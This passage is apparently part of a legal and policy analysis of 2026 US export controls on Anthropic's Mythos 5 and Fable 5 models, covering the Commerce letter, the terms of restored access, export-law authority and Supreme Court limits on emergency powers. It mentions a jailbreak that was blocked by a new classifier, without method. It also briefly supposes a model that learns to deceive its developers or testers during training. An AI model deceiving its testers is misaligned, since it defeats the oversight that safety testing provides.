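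Anthropic has the better evidence on this jailbreak, since it named the models that could do the same thing and the government published no technical findings. But officials had a reasonable broader worry that a complete jailbreak of Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos, would have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself thought only trusted organizations should have.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it anywhere in the world, including foreign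 nationals inside the United States, such as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A user with a Chicago internet address might be a citizen, a permanent resident (whom the export rules treat like a citizen) or a student on a visa. Each session with the student could have been a violation, so Anthropic blocked access for all users.

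### How access came back, and on what terms

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On June 26 he lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

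According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

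Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that CAISI had tested the safeguards. For future models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access and staff to work alongside the testers. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks, help develop a common industry standard, and provide teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research and government testing.

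These terms went well beyond keeping a model out of foreign hands, but the government did not clearly require all of them:

| Demand | What Anthropic did or promised | Did the government require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report malicious activity and serious jailbreaks | Malicious activity was in the June 30 letter |
| Testing | Let CAISI test the safeguards, and give early access to some future models | The letter required work on release protocols, but no known term required a particular test |
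| Changing a product | Train a new classifier for Fable | Probably, in practice, though no published order required it |
| Withholding a product | Take both models offline | Yes for foreign nationals, but not for Americans |
| Devoting research effort | Provide teams and computing power for joint research | Not among the reported conditions |

The classifier is the closest the episode came to compulsory safety work. Lutnick never publicly ordered Anthropic to build it, but he withdrew the controls on the basis of the risks the models "now" presented, according to his announcement as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes him as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had a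 clear reason to fix the weakness even without a formal order, because its main new product was offline.

The safety benefit of the fix is less clear. Anthropic regarded the behavior in Amazon's report as low risk, and said the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which weakens the case for taking the model offline. But if the government was right about the danger, it got a fix in under three weeks, far faster than it could have written a regulation.

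Of everything in the episode, Anthropic's promise of computing power came closest to a research obligation. But the company described its commitments as a mix of existing work and its own proposals, didn't say how much computing power it would provide, and tied the resources to shared work with the government. It may have felt pressure to be generous, but there is no public sign that Lutnick demanded a share of its research budget.

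### From the export statute to the letter

The power behind the June 12 letter comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes Commerce to control exports of civilian products that also have military or intelligence uses. Unlike the DPA, the statute has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also ran the 2024 survey of AI developers, administers it through a rulebook called the Export Administration Regulations. For a license requirement to apply, several things normally have to be true:

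1. There is an item that the rules cover. It can be a physical product, software or "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.
2. The company exports it. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export, and so is emailing the design for the chip.
3. A rule requires a license for that export. Most requirements depend on a public control list and the destination, but some depend on who will use the item and for what.
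4. The company applies, and the government grants the license, refuses it or grants it with conditions. Until then, the company cannot make the export.

The deemed export rule extends the second step to people inside the United States. If a company shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer working in California on a visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule matters for AI because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers.

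An "is informed" letter speeds up the third step by letting the bureau tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular item, without drafting an industry-wide rule and taking comments. The bureau has used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips, including Nvidia's, to China. Other companies may not know that a letter exists or what standard the bureau applied.

Lutnick cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that allows "is informed" letters where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national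 security.

Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick's restriction covered every foreign person, including civilians in Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify so broad a restriction.

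The statutory ground has a procedural problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the steps that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, including consultation among agencies and public notice. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, who had attacked the Biden administration's use of the DPA in 2024. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, confirmed that the "is informed" letter had not gone through an interagency review and maintained that it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about what the regulation requires for such a letter, but that does not settle whether Lutnick followed the steps in section 4817.

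In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have brought some model weights into the ordinary licensing system by adding them to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said stifled American innovation. A year later Commerce therefore had no list entry for frontier models and had to rely on a letter to one company.

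### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question into Claude and reads the answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found Commerce's authority plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's supply chain designation. But he thinks the strength of the case depends on exactly what the government is controlling.

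Export controls apply most clearly to model weights, which are the technology itself: anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Claude's users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so a license requirement for weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to fix the security problem.

The government could also treat a model's answers as exports. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for computer attacks. A working attack program that Claude wrote for a user in Shenzhen might therefore qualify, but an answer unrelated to controlled items would not. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block dangerous answers, so the only safe course was to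 block every answer. The legal case would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless was more sympathetic to the government, finding it persuasive that officials should stop a possible export first and settle the technical argument afterward. Such caution makes sense for an item that nobody can take back, but it doesn't make something an export if the law doesn't treat it as one.

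Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against Commerce's position. The deemed export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and a person using Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one. The bureau had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

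Commerce's best reply is that another developer can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. This is done through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read. It excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

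The comparison is helpful but slightly oversimplified, because distillation can be done on an industrial scale without recovering the original weights. Even so, distillation is a reason to restrict customers who send millions of suspicious questions, but a poor reason to restrict people with ordinary requests, such as help with a cover letter.

Mayer Brown points to further evidence against Commerce. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the software or technology itself. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

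The strength of Commerce's position varies a lot from one person to another:

| Who gets access | What that person receives | Commerce's case that this is an export |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Germany that downloads the weights | A complete copy of the model | Strong |
| An Anthropic engineer on a visa who works with the weights | The technology itself, inside the United States | Fairly strong, as a deemed export |
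| A user abroad who gets working attack code | One dangerous answer | Plausible |
| A user abroad who gets help with a cover letter | An ordinary answer | Weak |
| A foreign student in Boston who gets the same help | An ordinary answer, inside the United States | Weak |
| An American citizen in Ohio | Any answer | None |

Lutnick's June 12 letter covered every row of the table except the last. It controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, so it doesn't fit the theory that dangerous answers are exports. A ban on all foreign use probably went further than an ordinary reading of the rules allows.

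Commerce has better options. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to specify which technical features make a model subject to control. All developers would then know the standard. Commerce would still have to explain why using a hosted model counts as exporting it, unless Congress passes the remote access bill. The president's sanctions powers under IEEPA already cover some cloud services, but that statute protects "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay it would be an even weaker basis for the letter.

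### What a court could review

A company might struggle to win in court even if it has the better reading of the rules. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from that review, and from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments.

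A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, or that an official acted ultra vires, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress granted. Courts rarely accept ultra vires claims, which the Supreme Court compared to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the decision because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute.

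So the company would have to persuade a judge that Commerce's reading was plainly beyond the statute, not just that using a hosted model probably isn't an export. The bureau's old opinions would help, but they interpret the bureau's own rules, and an agency can change its interpretation.

A constitutional claim might do better. A developer could argue that a ban on access restricts speech, or that officials were retaliating for its public criticism. Anthropic could have quoted Hegseth, who had celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon was right to drop the company. But Lutnick ran a different department and could cite his own security concern, so the link to the Pentagon dispute would have been harder to prove than in Anthropic's California case.

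Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed suit on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before a judge had ruled on that question. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may get a company a faster and better result than litigating.

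The penalties also encourage negotiation. A willful violation of the ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, far more than the maximum penalties under the DPA. Even an executive who was fairly sure that Lutnick had misread the law would have been foolish to risk those penalties by leaving Fable running over the weekend.

### The unpublished framework

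Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, but the White House declined to publish it. The order had classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On August 4 officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), those present agreed to the arrangement. Several people who had been briefed told Axios, in a *Scoop* (2026) published the same day, that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national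 security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The most demanding term seems to concern the developers' own staff. During the 30-day review, companies would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan notes that earlier proposals often overlooked how companies use unreleased models internally. If the reports are right, the government addressed that problem in a voluntary document, but nobody has explained what "limit" means or what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

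The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. The exemption spares smaller American developers a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. It also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, though their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American review.

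Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework's publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it as still unreleased that month, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found no change on October 13. A Semafor writer took a more relaxed view and thought the government was still inventing a system more than hiding one. This may well be true, but it is not very reassuring for a developer that has to plan a release.

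### Whether voluntary review is now licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model, whatever the order says. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, an unlikely ally for the liberal think tank, used almost the same phrase. Their argument rests mainly on what happened to OpenAI after the letter to Anthropic.

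OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. At the government's request, it limited the launch to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the process was not quite optimal. In early July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. By delaying the wide release and waiting for clearance, OpenAI acted much as if it needed a license.

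Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

The evidence supports the charge of licensing in practice for closed models with strong hacking abilities, because their developers have good reason to expect an export order if they ignore a request to delay release. It is not licensing in the strict sense, since no law requires American developers to get approval before releasing a model, and a developer that released one without approval would break no rule unless Commerce had already sent it a letter. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat, since it had cooperated with government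 testers since 2024. The clearest test would be a developer that openly refused a request to delay.

In some respects developers would be better off with a real license. A license applicant can normally read the standard, learn why the agency refused, and appeal. It can also rely on the license once it is granted. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but it still received the export letter three days after release. The June 30 approval left Commerce free to reverse its decision.

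The Constitution limits how much officials can pressure companies to comply with a "voluntary" system when speech is involved. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had asked distributors to stop selling certain books and hinted at prosecution, and the Supreme Court treated the request as unlawful censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that a regulator may not threaten companies in order to punish or suppress someone else's views. These cases would help a developer if officials targeted its model for its politics, but would help less if they asked it to fix a hacking risk, because officials may generally warn a company that they will use a lawful power for its proper purpose.

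### How much safety work the threat can produce

As a route to safety obligations, this approach has a major advantage over the DPA because it has already got a developer to withdraw a model and change its safeguards. It is also fast and can respond to a weakness that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, so a government that learned of a truly dangerous jailbreak would want something like it.

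But the export order's force in June depended partly on Anthropic's inability to tell Americans from foreigners, which was the only reason it had to cut off Americans. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users next time, it could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. Losing foreign customers and the help of foreign staff would still hurt the company, but it could resist for longer, and a model dangerous to the American public would stay on sale in America.

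The threat is also a poor fit for dangers that don't involve a foreign recipient. A model that deceives its developers during training, or that an American criminal uses to attack an American hospital, is a safety problem with no obvious export. Export controls would also do little about open-weight models once they are public, because the regulations generally exempt published software.

The arrangement also creates no duties that the public can enforce. The full terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, and other developers may not have accepted the same ones. If Anthropic fell short, Commerce could reimpose the license requirement, ignore the lapse or ask for something else. A later secretary could drop the arrangement without publishing anything. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should write proper standards if the government wants to switch models on and off. Amodei had called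 for a statutory power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived.

For now, the threat works best for demands closely tied to keeping a dangerous ability out of foreign hands, such as early access for testers, a delay, or a fix for a known weakness. A demand for general AI safety research would be much less connected to exports, even if officials made it a license condition. A developer would have more reason to refuse, and Commerce would find it harder to explain to a judge why an export law required the work.

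## Two Supreme Court limits: steel mills in 1952, tariffs in 2026

Commerce withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models before any judge had ruled on whether they were lawful. The best guides to how courts would treat a bold AI safety order are therefore two U.S. Supreme Court decisions on emergency measures against businesses outside AI. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which no statute had authorized. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, holding that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not give him as much power as he claimed.

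### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a body he had set up under the DPA, which was then little more than a year old. The board's report did not produce a settlement, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

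Truman had other legal options. The DPA still contained the requisition power that Congress dropped in 1953, but the government called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Selective Service Act let him seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory military order, but he would have had to place the order first. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, he could have asked a court to block the strike for up to 80 days. Congress had passed it over his veto, and many saw it as hostile to labor, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government argued that it had already delayed the strike for 99 days through mediation, and that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe.

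The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. While writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to stop strikes. Black also refused to stretch the president's role as commander in chief to cover labor disputes at home, which he called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

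Justice William Douglas warned that although Truman was using the seizure to bring about a wage increase, a later president could use the same power to prevent one. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic raised the same problem for AI safeguards, because a power used to require them could also be used to remove them.

### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. He described three situations, and an AI safety order could fall into any of them:

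- Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him. Example: Commerce uses section 705 of the DPA to ask developers for the results of safety tests they have already run.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Example: with no statute to cite, the president orders a developer to shut down a model that is attacking hospital computers.
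- Congress has ruled the action out, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". Example: the president rations AI chips among civilian buyers without making the findings that section 101(b) of the DPA requires.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had provided other procedures that Truman chose not to follow.

If a president ordered every developer to delay its next model and cited no statute, the order would be harder to classify. The government could argue that Congress has said almost nothing about AI safety, which would put the order in the zone of twilight. A developer could reply that Congress already decided in the DPA how presidents may direct industry for national defense, and that a president who ignores the Act's limits is doing what Truman did. The developer has the better argument, because a general delay is a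 rule for a whole industry and Congress has had time to write one.

The government would have a better case in a sudden attack. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, noted that the Court was not dealing with "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against him, thought that where Congress had laid down no procedure, the president's power would depend on how grave the crisis was. These opinions would be more useful to a president trying to stop a model already doing serious damage than to one worried about what next year's models might do.

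The Court has occasionally let a president act without clear authority from Congress. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld President Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the American hostages there. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension, but allowed it because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had gone along with it. No president can point to a similar history for AI.

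### What declaring a national emergency does

Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950 and cited it at the start of his seizure order, but the Supreme Court still struck the order down. A declaration of emergency gives a president power over a private company only if a statute ties such a power to the declaration.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register. He may not use any emergency power until he names the laws he intends to use, according to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order* (1976). The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

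In return, the declaration unlocks powers that Congress has written into other statutes and left on standby. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions. (Jackson mentioned in his 1952 opinion that a list from 1939 had 99.)

Declaring an emergency over advanced AI would not by itself impose any new duty on developers. The president would also have to name a statute whose emergency powers cover something developers do. A declaration would add little to his powers under the DPA, because he can already issue rated orders without one and would still have to make the findings required by section 101(b). He would be more likely to choose IEEPA, since its powers do depend on a declaration.

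A president can easily declare an emergency, but Congress has a hard time ending one. It can pass a joint resolution to do so, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

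### What IEEPA covers

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977, and presidents mostly use it for sanctions, such as freezing the American bank accounts of a foreign arms dealer. Before using it, the president must declare an emergency over a specific "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Any new threat requires a new declaration, according to the statute's text as published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions.

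The power then applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The president may investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in that property, including its purchase, use, transfer, import and export. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and 11 kinds of dealing, which combine into 99 possible actions. The president can also require people to keep records and report under oath on covered transactions, according to the text on OpenJurist, a public legal archive. This reporting power resembles section 705 of the DPA, but it requires a foreign connection instead of a defense purpose.

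The word "compel" might support an order requiring a developer to do safety work, but the foreign requirements exclude many of the cases that worry safety researchers. If a company in San Francisco trains a model that learns to deceive its testers, the danger begins in California and an American company owns the model. The government might find a foreign interest, such as a shareholder or customer abroad, because "any interest" is broad wording, but it would still need a threat that comes from outside the country. Foreign spies trying to steal the model's weights would meet that requirement much more easily than the model's own behavior.

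The president also cannot use IEEPA to regulate informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 with a list that began with publications, films and posters, then replaced it in 1994, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade law. The current version covers information in any format, with exceptions for some material that other laws control. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, in *TikTok v. Trump* and *Marland v. Trump*.

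An essay or summary from a foreign chatbot looks a lot like informational material, so a ban on the chatbot could run into the same problem. Model weights are a harder case because they are a large file of numbers that runs as software. Renting out computers is easier to regulate because the provider is selling a service.

### The proposed rule on cloud customers

The government has made one direct attempt to apply IEEPA to AI computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed in January 2024, would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do when someone opens an account. The rule rested on an emergency over foreign hacking that dates from 2015 and on an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI then added a reporting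 duty for large training runs.

Under that duty, a provider would have to tell Commerce when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict foreign hackers' access to American cloud services.

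For example, if a company in Singapore rented computers in Virginia to train such a model, the provider would have to check who the customer was and report the run. The provider would not have to report the run under this rule if a company in Boston trained the same model on the same computers, because IEEPA is a law about foreign dealings, even though the two models could be equally dangerous.

The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) objected that, nearly a decade into the hacking emergency, the government had published little about the exact threat or how the rule would reduce it. That is a fair criticism of the policy but a weaker legal objection, because a duty to identify foreign customers and report on their transactions is close to the ordinary use of IEEPA.

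Comments closed in April 2024, and there is no sign that Commerce ever issued a final rule. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting duty, though the Bureau of Industry and Security still lists the 2021 order among its authorities. When Commerce restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, it used export controls instead, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

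### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court considered whether IEEPA lets a president impose tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He put a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, then added a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total duty on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

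On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. (It sent the case brought by Learning Resources itself back for dismissal, because that company had sued in the wrong court. The ruling came in a companion case.)

The government relied on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. The six justices in the majority agreed that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Many laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included a power to tax. IEEPA also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's almost 50 years.

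The majority split over the major questions doctrine:

| Justices | Did IEEPA allow the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, and the government could not meet it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court did not need it, because an ordinary reading gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA was clear enough in any case |

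Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also relied on the committee reports that Congress wrote when it passed IEEPA.

The doctrine began with cases about domestic agencies. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt. The majority doubted that Congress would hand over so large a decision in such general words, even if their dictionary meanings might have allowed it. Roberts applied the same reasoning to the tariffs. He refused to make an exception for emergency statutes and quoted Robert Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

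The justices who apply the doctrine also disagree about what it requires. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power, so a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear words in the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as part of reading a law in context, and would accept less explicit evidence that Congress granted the power. Barrett might therefore vote to uphold an AI order with decent but imperfect support in the statute, while Gorsuch votes to strike it down.

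### Why a safety order could fail

Suppose a president used Title I of the DPA to forbid every frontier developer from releasing a new model until it passed a government safety test. A developer could argue that this was a new and major use of an old law. Gorsuch and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who disagreed about the tariffs, both asked much the same questions to decide whether a claimed power is suspicious:

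- Is the power new? Title I dates from 1950, and presidents have used it to get goods made and delivered. No president appears to have used it to keep a product off the whole market because the product was dangerous.
- How have earlier administrations read the law? They have read it broadly, but as a law about supply.
- Does the power suit the official who claims it? This helps the government somewhat, since Commerce has an office that tests AI models. But the officials who run Title I mainly manage orders and shortages.
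- Is the wording oblique? The government would have to find a power to license AI in a sentence about allocating "materials, services, and facilities".

The developer could also adapt Roberts's argument about tariffs. Roberts showed that when Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it says so and usually adds limits, such as a maximum rate or a required investigation. Congress likewise wrote separate laws requiring federal approval for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors, and gave the agencies standards and procedures to follow. If the DPA already let a president require safety approval for any technology he called essential to national defense, Congress would have had much less need for those laws.

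This is a strong case against a general ban on unapproved models, but a weaker one against narrower orders. The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required a modest amount of paperwork from a small group of companies. It is hard to call that a question of vast economic importance, and section 705 expressly gives the power to require reports. After a case in which the government itself valued the stakes in trillions of dollars, a court seems unlikely to apply the doctrine to the 2023 duty, though Mehra thought one might.

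### How the government could reply

The government's most useful material is in Kavanaugh's dissent. He argued that Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers over national security and foreign policy because it cannot predict what they will face, and that judges should read those laws as written. By his count, at most three justices had applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, three had dissented from doing so, and three did not accept the doctrine at all. He concluded that its role in such cases was "at least an open question".

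Gorsuch conceded part of this. He thought the doctrine might have less force where the president has his own constitutional powers over the subject, such as command of the armed forces. Trump's lawyers admitted that he had no such power over peacetime tariffs. A president who required safety tests for a model that the Air Force was about to use would have a much stronger case.

The government could strengthen that argument with *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which Kavanaugh discussed at length. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized force without mentioning detention, but the Court held that detaining enemy fighters was a normal part of fighting a war. By the same logic, testing equipment is a normal part of buying it for an army, so the Pentagon could make red-teaming a condition of a rated order even if Congress had not mentioned it.

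But the government would struggle to put a ban on public releases in the same category. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have all applied the doctrine to domestic policy, so if a court saw the ban as domestic, as many as six justices might demand clear authority for it. The government would point to competition with China and to foreign hackers. Gorsuch answered that kind of argument by noting that climate change and COVID-19 were global problems too, and the Court still applied the doctrine to rules about power plants and workplace vaccination. In 1952, Robert Jackson was similarly willing to give the president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to direct industry at home.

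Thomas would be an uncertain vote for the government for another reason. In his own dissent, he argued that Congress may let presidents make rules for foreign trade, but may not hand over its core power to set the rules under which people lose life, liberty or property. Letting a president write safety rules for American companies and enforce them with fines and prison would be close to what Thomas thinks Congress cannot do.

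Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson are also hard to predict. Kagan and Sotomayor have read broad safety laws generously, including one that the Biden administration used to require vaccination or testing at large workplaces. But unlike that law, which was expressly about safe working conditions, Title I is not about safety.

The government's best argument from the wording of the DPA comes from the 2026 majority opinion. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Court had let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that mentioned only adjusting imports. Roberts explained that the oil law let the president take such action as he "deems necessary", and that IEEPA has no language so sweeping. Title I of the DPA has similar language, allowing orders that the president "deems necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. All six justices in the majority joined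 the passage in which Roberts treats such wording as important.

That would probably help a president defend his choice of which contracts to put first or which company to give an order to. It would do less to show that a safety ban is an allocation, because the phrase gives him discretion over how to use a power that Congress defined elsewhere in the sentence. The pending reform bill, H.R. 7688, would weaken the argument slightly by deleting "or appropriate".

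An unlawful order can have effects that a court cannot undo. Truman held the steel mills for less than eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, but Trump collected tariffs under IEEPA for about a year, and Kavanaugh expected the refunds to be a "mess". If an unlawful order kept a developer's model off the market for months, a court could not give that time back. A president who wanted only a short delay might therefore get it even if the Court later struck down the order, unless a judge suspended the order at the start.

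## Paying for safety research, or letting rivals agree on it

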